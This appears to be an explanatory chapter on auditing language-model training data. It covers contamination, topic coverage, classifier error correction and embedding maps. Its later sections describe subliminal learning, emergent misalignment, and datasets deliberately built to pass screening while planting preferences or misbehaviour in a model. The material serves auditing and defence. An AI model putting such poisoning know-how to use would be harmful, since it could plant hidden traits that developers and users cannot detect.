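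Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, give a more alarming result. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text with anywhere from 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with written solutions. They then fitted the models' loss on the test set to the formula

loss = E + k ÷ Cᵅ

where C is the amount of computation used in training and k and α are constants. As C grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so E is the lowest loss that any amount of training could reach. With clean data, E was 3.594. With just one copy of the test set, almost all of the models had a lower loss than that, so by this measure a single copy was worth more than unlimited computation.

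That comparison relies on extrapolating from five small models, and a lower loss did not mean more correct answers. With up to 10 copies, accuracy stayed near that of the clean models, and it rose sharply only at about 100. The gains vanished when the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers, which suggests that the models had memorised the solutions. But the clean models solved at most 0.04% of the altered problems, so this experiment can't show how contamination affects a model that can solve them.

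Schaeffer and colleagues also found that training on fresh text weakened the effect, as Bordt and colleagues had. The two teams disagree mainly about how worrying a few copies are. Both studied exact copies in pretraining, so neither result applies directly to reworded questions in fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning comes near the end of training, and little new text follows to weaken the effect of those questions.

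To test that case, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 examples, 500 of which were semantic duplicates of 125 MuSR mysteries, four for each. After ten passes through the data, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained on clean data, even on mysteries without duplicates. For Olmo 3, the difference appeared only late in training and arose partly because the model trained on clean data got worse. The team calls four duplicates of each mystery per 10,000 examples realistic because that matches the rate estimated from MBPP. If that estimate is too high, or if developers make fewer passes through the data, the effect in practice will be smaller.

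Removing contamination may also have little effect on benchmark scores. *IronLLM* (2026), which describes a family of small models, used n-gram matching to look for contamination in the pretraining data and embeddings to look for it in the fine-tuning data. A language model and then people checked the fine-tuning pairs with a similarity above 0.8. After decontamination, scores on most benchmarks differed only slightly. This is weak evidence that contamination is harmless, because such a high threshold may have left many semantic duplicates in place.

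An auditor can't tell from the number of duplicates alone how much a benchmark score is inflated. The stage of training at which the duplicates appear matters at least as much. With a limited budget, it makes sense to search the fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data first, because these datasets are small enough to embed in full and come late in training, which leaves the model little time to forget them.

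## Judging whether a corpus covers some subjects too much or too little

A map alone can't show that a corpus has too little of a subject. Every dot represents a document in the corpus, and a blank area doesn't correspond to any missing subject. An auditor who wants to call a subject's share too small has to compare it with a reference distribution, a stated standard of what the corpus should contain.

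### Choosing a reference

Suppose 0.2% of the documents in a corpus are in a certain language. Whether that is too little depends on what it is compared with.

| Reference | Share of the language | Verdict on 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| People who speak it, worldwide | 1.5% | Far too little |
| People expected to use the model | 0.4% | Too little |
| Another training corpus | 0.2% | About the same |
| Pages on the web | 0.1% | More than expected |

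All four verdicts are correct, but they are for different questions. The number of speakers matters if the model is supposed to serve everyone equally, while the number of expected users matters if the developer cares mainly about its customers. Comparing the corpus with the web shows whether filtering removed the language. Another training corpus is the easiest reference to obtain, but it may have the same gaps.

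Coverage of subjects is harder to judge than coverage of languages because there is no census from which to work out how much of a corpus should be about medicine. An auditor usually has to compare the corpus with its expected uses or with another corpus, and should report which comparison they used along with their conclusion.

### Counting documents by category

A sounder method than reading a map is to define categories, assign every document to one, count the documents in each and compare their shares with the reference. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) classified and counted the pages in 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text. They assigned each page to one of 24 topics, such as health or religion, and separately to one of 24 formats, such as news article or product page.

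The team drafted the categories from existing web directories, had the language model Llama-3.1-405B sort sample pages, and revised the definitions it had trouble applying. For example, they merged comment sections with discussion forums because models couldn't reliably tell them apart. Running such a large model on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so they trained two small classifiers to reproduce its labels.

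The largest topics were entertainment (8.1%) and politics (7.9%), while science and technology made up 4.1%. Personal blogs were by far the largest format, at 22.9%, and academic writing made up only 2.7%.

The classifiers agreed with the large model on 93.5% of topic labels and 91.8% of format labels. Agreement fell to 87.1% for the worst topic and 80.5% for the worst format. These figures cover only pages on which the large model was at least 75% confident, which excludes 14% of topic labels and 21% of format labels. They also measure agreement with a model, not with people, so the true accuracy is probably lower.

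Clusters are a poor substitute for these categories. The team divided the same corpus into 24 clusters with k-means and measured how closely the clusters matched the categories, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The clusters scored 0.46 against the topics but only 0.13 against the formats, and using 576 clusters hardly changed this. An auditor who relied on clusters could easily miss that the corpus has many blogs and few academic papers.

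Categories still involve arbitrary choices. The beekeeping post could count as "Home & Hobbies", which includes gardening and pets, or as "Industrial", which includes agriculture. A subject's share also depends on whether one counts documents or tokens. If academic papers make up 1% of documents but are ten times as long as the rest, they contain about 9% of the tokens.

### The same corpus against different uses

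Wettig and colleagues also estimated which mixture of topics would best prepare a model for two benchmarks, MMLU (exam questions) and HellaSwag (common sense). They trained 512 small models on different mixtures, fitted a statistical model that predicts benchmark loss from the mixture, and searched for the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. The last column gives the topic shares after filtering with FineWeb-Edu, which selects pages for educational value.

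| Topic | Corpus | Mixture for MMLU | Mixture for HellaSwag | After FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 26.3% | 2.3% | 15.8% |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.0% | 5.1% | 14.3% |
| Home and hobbies | 5.9% | 1.1% | 16.5% | 3.0% |
| Sports and fitness | 7.3% | 0.1% | 12.3% | 1.5% |

Judged by MMLU, the corpus has far too little science and far too much sport, but judged by HellaSwag, it has too much science and too little sport. The science figure for MMLU might have been even higher if the search had been able to raise a topic to more than 6.5 times its share of the corpus.

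These references have some practical value. When the team trained larger models on a topic mixture chosen for both benchmarks, the average score on nine benchmarks rose from 51.6% to 53.7%. But the team warns that the predictions are sensitive to noise and may not hold for models of other sizes. A benchmark is also a narrow standard, since people may ask a model about sport even if few MMLU questions cover it.

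### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

A classifier's raw count can be badly wrong for a rare subject. Suppose 1% of documents are truly about beekeeping. The classifier has 90% recall, and it wrongly flags 2% of the documents about other things (its false-positive rate). Then

measured share = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

= 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0288, or about 2.9%

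The measured share is nearly three times the true one, because 2% of a very large group outnumbers 90% of a small one. Solving the equation for the true share gives a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true share = (measured share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

= (0.0288 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01, or 1%

Multiplying the flagged share by precision and dividing by recall gives the same answer, but an auditor can't reuse one corpus's precision figure for another. This classifier's precision is 31% here but would be 83% in a corpus where 10% of documents were about beekeeping.

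The correction depends on accurate estimates of the classifier's error rates. Suppose the auditor estimated the false-positive rate by checking 1,000 documents on other subjects, of which the classifier wrongly flagged 20. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 1.2% to 3%, which puts the corrected share between zero and 1.9%. Checking 20,000 documents would narrow the range for the corrected share to between 0.8% and 1.2%. An error in the recall estimate matters much less. If recall were really 80%, the corrected share would be 1.1%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when a classifier is weak, because the denominator in the formula is then close to zero.

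*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest handles this. The company estimates error rates on a random part of the same sample it uses to measure prevalence, because examples chosen for convenience can give misleading rates. As a rule of thumb, it applies the correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share. In the beekeeping example, the false-positive rate is more than two-thirds of the measured share.

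No correction can help if the classifier flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies automated checks on AI agents, points out that a count near zero from a classifier with low recall gives almost no information about the true share.

**Comparing two corpora.** False positives also make corpora look more alike than they are. If 1% of one corpus and 2% of another are about beekeeping, the same classifier will report 2.9% and 3.8%, so the second corpus will appear to have only about a third more beekeeping than the first, when it has twice as much. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, derives this effect and finds it is worst for rare categories. The derivation assumes the error rates are the same in both samples. If the false-positive rate were 2% on news articles but 3% on forum posts, the classifier would report more beekeeping on the forums even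 if both had 1%.

### Looking for gaps by eye

Counting can only find gaps in categories that somebody has thought of. A practitioner at Apple, interviewed for *Exploring Empty Spaces* (Yeh, Ren and colleagues, 2024), asked, "How do you know what's missing?" The researchers built Amplio, a tool that shows a text dataset on a UMAP map and helps users write new texts to fill the gaps.

They tested it with 18 of Apple's red-teamers, whose job is to provoke unsafe behaviour from AI models. Each had a map of 1,000 prompts, drawn at random from a public Anthropic dataset, and tried to make the collection more diverse. After exploring the map for about five minutes, the red-teamers spent about eight minutes on each of three ways to generate new prompts from an existing one: adding or removing concepts, blending it with a second prompt, and giving instructions to a language model.

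The participants generated 1,218 prompts, about 68 each. Seven participants started with clusters that had few points, four looked for controversial or interesting categories, four looked for points far from the rest, and three started with very short or very long prompts. Different participants generally filled different parts of the map. Participants rated the tool 4.67 out of 5 for ease of use.

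This is good evidence that a map can help people come up with ideas, but weak evidence that the gaps it shows are real. The study had no comparison group that worked without a map, and nobody tested whether the new prompts exposed more failures in a model. Fourteen of the 18 participants preferred the language-model method, which writes new prompts without using embeddings. Yeh and colleagues concede that empty spaces on the flat map may not correspond to gaps in the full embeddings. Participants noticed a related distortion when they blended two prompts and the result landed away from the line between them.

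The team defines an empty space as a part of the *desired* distribution with few or no data points, but the map didn't include a desired distribution, so the red-teamers supplied one from their knowledge of how people misuse models. One of them asked for the tool to include the team's existing list of safety categories. That would combine the map with counting by category, since an expert can use the map to think of a missing subject and then add it to the list.

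### Measuring slant with a pair of phrases

De Dampierre and colleagues also used Bunka to measure bias without training a classifier. They subtracted the embedding of "this is about the past" from that of "this is about the future" to get an axis, which they call a semantic frame. Each document's score is its cosine similarity to this axis, so a positive score counts as future and a negative one as past. They made a second axis for work and leisure.

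They applied both to 9,333 community-written prompts. By this measure, 85.8% were about the future, 76.8% about work, and 69.2% about both. (The paper gives 13.2% for leisure, but its other figures imply 23.2%.) The method takes a few seconds, whereas classifying 10,000 texts with the language model Mistral-7B took 15 minutes.

However, a score of zero isn't necessarily neutral. A model's embeddings often have a large part in common. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) averaged one multilingual model's embeddings of 10,000 English sentences, and the average had a length of about 0.85, where 1 would mean that all the embeddings were identical. Subtracting one phrase's embedding from the other's removes this common part from the axis but not from the documents. If the common part points slightly towards "future", it raises every document's score. Suppose it adds 0.05, and the scores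 would otherwise follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. Then 84% of the documents would score above zero and count as being about the future, even though the collection was balanced.

De Dampierre and colleagues checked the scores against Mistral-7B's classification. The two agreed more closely when the team left out documents with scores near zero, but the reported percentages appear to include those documents. The team also acknowledges that the embedding model has its own biases, which need to be separated from those of the data.

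Even accurate percentages would not show that the prompts were skewed. People often ask a chatbot for help with something they are about to do, so a high share of prompts about the future may be what a developer wants. A more useful test would score a second collection, such as a sample of real users' requests, on the same axis and compare the two distributions, since any bias in the embedding model would affect both.

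### Two corpora on one map

Plotting two corpora on the same map in different colours lets readers compare their coverage. Wang and colleagues plot image-generator prompts and the resulting images this way, using an embedding model that accepts both text and pictures. In their example, a fictional researcher sees fewer images than prompts in the "movie" region and a dense region of "art portraits" among the images, and guesses that the generator has trouble with photorealistic faces.

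On a map that colours documents by corpus, a region with only one colour shows that the documents there have few close neighbours from the other corpus. A difference in subject is a reasonable guess at the cause, but the map doesn't establish it, because there are several other possible causes. For example, the embedding model may place a picture of a film scene away from the words that describe it.

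Unequal sample sizes can make two corpora look different on a map even when their content is identical. Suppose an auditor maps 900,000 documents from one such corpus and 100,000 from the other, colouring each dot by corpus. A small region of 20 dots has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of containing none from the smaller sample, so among 500 such regions, about 60 would appear to belong to the larger sample alone. The colours can also mislead in larger regions. If 80% of a region's dots come from the larger sample, that corpus appears to dominate, but the smaller sample supplies 20% of the dots, twice the expected share. Using equally sized random samples avoids the second problem and greatly reduces the first.

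If the auditor projects two corpora separately, positions on one map can't be compared with positions on the other. If the software fits the map to one corpus and then adds the other, it has to place documents on subjects that only the second corpus covers among unrelated documents from the first, which hides a real difference. Projecting both together is better, but it can exaggerate small differences. For example, if every page in one corpus keeps the same website header, those pages may be one another's nearest neighbours. UMAP then has few links between the two corpora and may draw two separate regions for the same subject.

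Differences of language or source can separate documents on the same subject even without a header. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* describes a test on two collections of Swiss legal texts in German, French and Italian. K-means, run without language labels, produced clusters that matched the languages so closely that removing the differences between clusters helped retrieval as much as removing the differences between languages. An auditor who overlays a German corpus and a French one could therefore see two one-coloured regions even if every document in one were a translation of a document in the other.

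An auditor who finds a one-sided region can take a few of its documents and search the full embeddings of the other corpus for their nearest neighbours. If the neighbours cover the same subject, the gap is not real. If they don't, the gap may be real, or the search may have missed documents on the subject because they differ in language or style. The auditor can then use a classifier to count the documents on that subject in both corpora.

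### Languages and dialects

An embedding model that handles a language badly can make the data in that language look poor. *Steering beyond Language* (2026) tested embeddings from the language model LLaMA-2-7B on 1,500 sentences, each in eight languages. On a t-SNE map, the sentences grouped by language rather than meaning. In 36.2% of comparisons, the original sentence was closer to an unrelated sentence than to its own translation. LLaMA-2 is an older model that was not trained to produce embeddings, so models trained for that purpose should do better.

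Some models also squeeze certain languages into a small part of the embedding space. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) measured the average cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between different image captions in the same language. It was 0.58 for English and 0.71 for German, but only 0.38 for Swahili and 0.43 for Filipino. The problem doesn't affect every language with little training data, since the distances for Hindi and Bengali were 0.62 and 0.65.

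An embedding map can show a false gap when pages in one language are squeezed close together. In a multilingual corpus, k-means might divide the English pages into clusters on medicine, farming and football but put all the Swahili pages into one cluster, which the labelling program would call "Swahili web pages". An auditor reading the labels would find medicine in English and none in Swahili, even if both languages had the same share of medical pages.

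More encouragingly, most of the 30 broad topics in *Trilingual Topic Modeling of Sri Lankan Parliamentary Debates* (2026) contained speeches in more than one language, which the paper attributes to a strong multilingual embedding model. But parliamentary debates are a single, fairly uniform source. *Claim2Vec* (2026), which clusters claims for fact-checkers, found consistently lower error rates for languages such as English, French and Arabic than for some others, and suggests that the model may have had less training data in those other languages.

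Counting by category doesn't remove the problem, because classifiers can have the same weakness. Suppose 4% of the pages in each language are medical, and the classifier's recall is 90% in English but 50% in Swahili. Ignoring false positives, it will label 3.6% of the English pages and 2.0% of the Swahili pages as medical. To correct this, the auditor needs separate error rates for each language, so someone who reads Swahili must check a random sample of the Swahili pages. The auditor can also translate a few hundred English pages on known subjects into Swahili and check whether the classifier still labels them correctly.

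Dialects are easier to overlook because the metadata often doesn't distinguish them. A language detector with no category more specific than "German" may count Swiss German as German, so the total for German would look adequate even if the corpus contained no dialect. Or it may give dialect pages a low confidence score, and a filter may remove them. The auditor would have to add dialects as categories and test the detector on each one. A reference distribution is also harder to choose for a dialect than for a language, because many dialect speakers write mostly in the standard language, so the number of speakers overstates how much text there is to collect.

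## Training data that looks harmless but changes a model's behaviour

Developers can search, count and classify documents to learn what they say. They also need to know how training on those documents changes a model, which can be very different from what the content suggests. For example, training on a list of numbers can give a model a favourite animal, and training on a set of ordinary programming answers can lead it to give dangerous medical advice.

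An embedding depends only on the text and the embedding model. The effect of training on that text also depends on the model being trained, the rest of the data and the training settings, so an embedding map can show at most the content of the documents.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that one language model can pass a trait to another through data with no visible link to the trait, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the design:

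1. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. Software discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A fresh copy of the same model, the student, trains on the remaining sequences without the instruction about the animal.
4. Researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

In one of Nief and colleagues' settings, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

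Training on any numbers might change a model's answers, so researchers also train control students on numbers from a model without the trait. *Beyond Owls* (2026) used the same kind of control to study a skill. A teacher that had learned to count letters answered 11,000 general instructions. A student trained on its answers became 16.8 percentage points better at counting letters, while a control student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions did not improve.

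### The shared starting point

Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models with different starting weights, and gave a mathematical reason. If teacher and student start from the same weights, a small training step on the teacher's output can move the student towards the teacher or sideways, but not away.

A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how training on numbers can pass on a liking for cats. Both weights start at 0. The model's liking for cats is a, and its output on number prompts is a + b. Training the teacher to like cats raises a to 2, which also raises its number output to 2. The student starts with both weights at 0 and is trained to match that number output. Training changes both weights equally, so the student ends with a = 1 and b = 1, and has half the teacher's liking for cats. In a student with a different starting point, these outputs may depend on other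 weights. If its number output were b + c, the student could match the teacher's numbers without changing a.

Later work relaxed the condition. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of students and counted how many preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. All rows of the table use only Pythia, a family of small open models, except the last, which pairs Pythia with another family, OLMo.

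| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Not even the architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, but transfer is much weaker without it. A smaller experiment can easily miss such a weak effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animals with an OLMo teacher and a Qwen-family student, and found no increase for any of them.

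The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on to the weights. Transfer was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also mostly disappeared when the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) differed between training and testing. However, Tang and colleagues did observe transfer when training all the weights of a much smaller model.

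### Why the trait has no place on a map

Training on the same number sequences can make one student model prefer wolves and leave another unchanged. The map of those sequences is identical in both cases, so no region of it can correspond to "makes a model prefer wolves". The link between the numbers and wolves is in the models' weights, which an embedding of the text doesn't include.

The text does contain a statistical trace. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. These kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. In other models, shuffling the numbers destroys the signal, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026). An auditor who also had numbers from the unmodified model might notice that the frequencies differ, but could not tell from this that the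 difference concerns wolves.

Reading the data doesn't help either. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built four datasets that looked unrelated to the preferences they were meant to induce. A keyword search and the language model GPT-4o found nothing suspicious in any of them, because the team had deliberately removed everything that such screening would catch. Yet training on one of them raised the share of answers in which the model Qwen3-14B named Ronald Reagan as its favourite leader from 9.4% to 98.4%.

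### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw without warning about it. The model then behaved badly far outside programming, which they called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives praise for Nazis, false answers to factual questions and dangerous medical advice as examples of this behaviour.

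Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the best-known rate, 20%, comes from eight questions that the original team selected because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Models trained on secure code did not show the effect. In the original tests, models whose training requests explained that the insecure code was for teaching did not show it either.

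*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reprints one of the flawed answers, a short function that checks whether a web address belongs to a company before fetching data from it. The check contains a dot that matches any character, so it accepts evil-mycompany.com, which an attacker could register, as well as alerts.mycompany.com. One backslash would fix it, so the safe and unsafe versions would have almost the same embedding, and a map would show both as ordinary programming text. Unlike the number sequences, this text contains a visible fault, which a security specialist could find, but the specialist would not learn from it that 6,000 such answers can change a model's medical advice.

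Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it consistently, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Wrong advice produces misalignment more effectively than insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports misalignment in models trained on incorrect answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

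The form of the data matters as well as its content. When Li and colleagues changed the format of the same material, for example by rewriting medical advice as code, misalignment fell by about half on average. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning models on human-written web pages about villains and domination did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning them on synthetic questions and answers based on the same pages did. Human-written text can also cause misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on chemistry answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. The answers with the most downvotes caused broad misalignment, and those with the most upvotes also did, to a lesser degree.

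People can also hide harm deliberately. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed that training data can pass safety screening and still misalign a model.

### Forecasting from the text

A dataset's content still gives some information about its effects. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked language models to read fine-tuning datasets and predict which of 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as flattery or deception, would increase. Each forecaster's score was the chance that it gave a higher risk to a random case where the behaviour increased than to a random case where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Leading models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. The team's own system scored 0.80 by combining a model's reading of the data with results from earlier training runs and the target model's existing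 tendencies.

This improvement is useful but covers only listed kinds of misbehaviour and datasets of about 1,000 examples. Models trained on real chat data filtered using the forecasts did better on multiple-choice tests, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

### Screening by activations

Another approach is to measure how the target model responds internally to each training example. A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a text. *Persona Vectors* (2025) compares the activations of a model under instructions to be evil with those under instructions to be kind. The difference is a direction, v, that represents the trait. Each training example then gets a score:

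score = v · (activations for the training answer − activations for the model's own answer)

A high score means the training answer is further in the "evil" direction than the model's own answer. A version that needs less compute leaves out the model's own answer.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) compares both versions with influence functions, a slower method that uses gradients. It times each on 1,000 examples.

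| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Activations for the training answer only | 57 seconds |
| Difference from the model's own answer | 142 seconds |
| Influence functions, excluding some costly preparation | 1,161 seconds |

The version that needed the least computation did best on a set of real assistant conversations. A model trained on the 5% of examples it rated safest scored 0.8 out of 100 for harmfulness, compared with 2.3 for a model trained on the full dataset, and followed instructions just as well. But on a dataset of faulty school mathematics, the same version sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples, probably because wrong sums don't resemble evil speech. The auditor also has to name the trait in advance.

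Wang and colleagues used a model's activations to forecast the effect of a whole dataset. They averaged the activations over the training examples, added the average to the model's activations while it answered test questions, and checked how the answers changed.

| Preference in Qwen3-14B | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
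| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecast was good for pandas, far too low for Reagan and in the wrong direction for New York. The team tried a range of strengths for the added activations and chose the best result, so an auditor who didn't know the right strength would probably do worse. They also didn't test datasets that mix harmless examples with biased ones, the kind an auditor would usually have.

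### Training-data attribution

Training-data attribution estimates how much each example contributed to a behaviour. If B is a score for the behaviour and L is the model's loss on one example, a small training step on that example changes the behaviour by about

change in B = −step size × (gradient of B · gradient of L)

Each gradient lists how the quantity would change with each weight. If training on the example pushes the weights in a direction that also raises B, the example gets a high score. Influence functions also correct for the shape of the loss on the rest of the data. This correction takes a lot of computation, and auditors can only approximate it for large models.

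Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested influence scores by removing examples and retraining. A model trained on bad career advice gave misaligned answers 45% of the time. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered this to 40%, removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%, and removing a random fifth barely changed it. The scores therefore contain information about which examples matter, but removing the most influential ones left most of the problem in place. The most influential examples also differed between models, so scores from one model worked less well for another.

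Results for subliminal learning are less consistent. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues tried three methods on three models in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026). For a preference for dogs in a Qwen model, training on the 30% of number sequences with the highest scores had the same effect as training on the full dataset, and removing high-scoring sequences greatly reduced the preference. The scores worked much less well for a preference for elephants in the same model. In an OLMo model, they were almost useless for choosing whole sequences, except when the preference was for dogs. Scoring individual tokens was more reliable, probably because the signal is concentrated in a few tokens spread over many sequences.

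*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several other studies in which influence scores only weakly matched the real effect of removing data. Paulo's and Weckbecker's teams began attribution with a model that already showed the behaviour. Attribution is therefore better suited to tracing a known fault than to finding an unknown one before training.

### Small trial trainings

The most direct test is to train a copy of the model on the data and see how its behaviour changes. For models with 12 to 14 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues' LoRA training runs took between 28 minutes and two hours on one A100 graphics processor, while their forecasts took 7 to 12 minutes. Training a copy is practical for a fine-tuning dataset, but not for every part of a pretraining corpus.

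A trial can miss an effect if it uses the wrong model. A student model from a different family than its teacher may show no sign of subliminal learning, and a small stand-in for a large model may not develop emergent misalignment. A trial can also miss an effect by ending too soon. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, the model had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 and still seemed aligned, but it became misaligned later. Stopping training early is a good way to avoid this misalignment, but a short trial is weak evidence of what longer training would do.

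An auditor who tests a model only with standard questions can miss harmful training data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmless conversations mixed with insecure code. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when they told the model to format its answers to the same questions as Python strings, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with only 20% insecure code in the mix.

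No method described here reliably finds an effect that nobody has thought to test for. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) accurately predicted subliminal transfer in a toy network before training, but found no test that could do this for the traits studied in real language models. Records of where the data came from are therefore valuable. If they identify the model that generated each document, an auditor can start the trial trainings with datasets whose source model shares a starting point with the model in development.

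## Testing a pattern seen on a map

A pattern on a map supports only a guess about the corpus. An auditor can test the guess without the map by turning it into a rule, running the rule over every document, and having someone read a sample of the documents it selects.

### From a clump of dots to a measured claim

Suppose an auditor maps a random million pages from a corpus of 100 million and notices a clump of hotel descriptions that look like machine-written filler. Testing this pattern takes five steps.

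1. **State a hypothesis that could be false.** "There is a strange cluster of hotel pages" can't fail. "At least half of the pages that use the phrase 'nestled in the heart of' three or more times are machine-written filler" can. The auditor should also write down what counts as filler before reading any more pages.

2. **Write a selector.** This is an explicit rule that software can run on every document. The cluster itself won't do, because it contains only documents on the map. A selector can use a phrase, a web address or a classifier's score. It can also use similarity to an example, but then the auditor has to embed all 100 million pages.

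3. **Count the matches in the whole corpus.** Say there are 240,000, or 0.24%. This is an exact count of pages with the phrase, not of filler.

4. **Label a blinded random sample beside a random control.** The auditor mixes 200 of the selected pages with 200 random pages from the corpus, hides their web addresses and gives them to a reader in random order. If the reader calls 150 of the selected pages filler, the selector's precision is 75%, which means about 180,000 filler pages. The control shows how often the reader says this about any page. If the reader calls one control page filler, the phrase is a good sign of filler. If the reader calls 140 of them filler, the phrase adds almost nothing.

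5. **Estimate what the selector misses.** The most direct method is to read random unselected pages, but rare filler requires a very large sample. A second selector gives a cheaper and less reliable estimate. Suppose a rule based on web addresses finds 120,000 filler pages, of which 60,000 also match the phrase rule. If the two rules are independent, the phrase rule has a recall of 60,000 ÷ 120,000 = 50%, and the corpus contains about 180,000 ÷ 0.5 = 360,000 filler pages. Real rules are seldom independent. If both work best on the output of the same program, they will overlap more than chance would predict, and the recall estimate will be too high.

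The pages in step 4 must be new to the auditor. Suppose a corpus has 200 clusters, 5% of the pages in each are filler, and the auditor reads ten pages from every cluster. About two clusters will show three or more filler pages by chance. An auditor who picks out those clusters and uses the same ten pages as evidence will report that at least 30% of each is filler, while a fresh sample would probably show about 5%. The simplest protection is to split the corpus at random before making the map, then explore one part and test on the other.

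### An audit of Slovak web text

Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, carried out most of these steps on the Slovak part of FineWeb2, which has 26.5 million documents. FineWeb2 is a collection of web text in more than a thousand languages. Its developers used one set of filtering rules for all the languages and could not test each language individually.

Claude Sonnet 5, a language-model agent, explored the documents without a map. It could count and group them by their metadata without limit, but could read at most 300 documents per run. Its instructions were to report selectors, measured counts and any evidence against each finding, and they didn't name any type of fault or neighbouring language. Three runs cost between $2.21 and $2.84 each and produced seven distinct findings.

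The largest was a content farm, a network of sites filled with machine-made text to attract search traffic. The farm appeared in all three runs. Its 1,408,437 documents made up 5.32% of the corpus but contained 12.3% of the words, because its pages were long. They were on randomly named subdomains of Google's free Firebase hosting service, and many of the names began with the Slovak for phrases such as "how to get rich". The pages joined unrelated scraps of text about finance, news and other subjects. The farm was almost absent before 2022 and made up 38.7% of one crawl in early 2023.

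The usual filters could not have caught the farm. Its pages had an average language score of 0.98, and the deduplication software found no large groups of near-copies. Even with stricter thresholds for language and duplication, 86.6% of the farm would have passed.

A native Slovak speaker then labelled documents without seeing their web addresses, metadata or the reason they were selected. The sample mixed documents from each finding with random controls, and the team had tried to exclude every document an agent had already read. A document counted as a defect if it was not mainly Slovak or was unusable junk.

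| Finding | Share of corpus | Documents labelled | Defect rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content farm | 5.32% | 19 | 0.74 (0.51–0.88) |
| Adult spam, incoherent text | 0.39% | 19 | 0.84 (0.62–0.94) |
| Adult spam, lists of keywords | 0.36% | 12 | 0.83 (0.55–0.95) |
| Machine-translated health articles | 0.28% | 14 | 0.07 (0.01–0.31) |
| Adult spam, doorway pages | 0.20% | 20 | 1.00 (0.84–1.00) |
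| Mixed Czech and Slovak | 0.17% | 21 | 0.81 (0.60–0.92) |
| Czech labelled as Slovak | 0.12% | 17 | 0.53 (0.31–0.74) |
| Random control | – | 25 | 0.08 (0.02–0.25) |

Six findings reached the team's threshold of 0.5, though "Czech labelled as Slovak" did so by a single document. The six cover only three separate faults, because the three adult-spam selectors all use the same profanity count and the two Czech selectors differ only in that one excludes the content farm.

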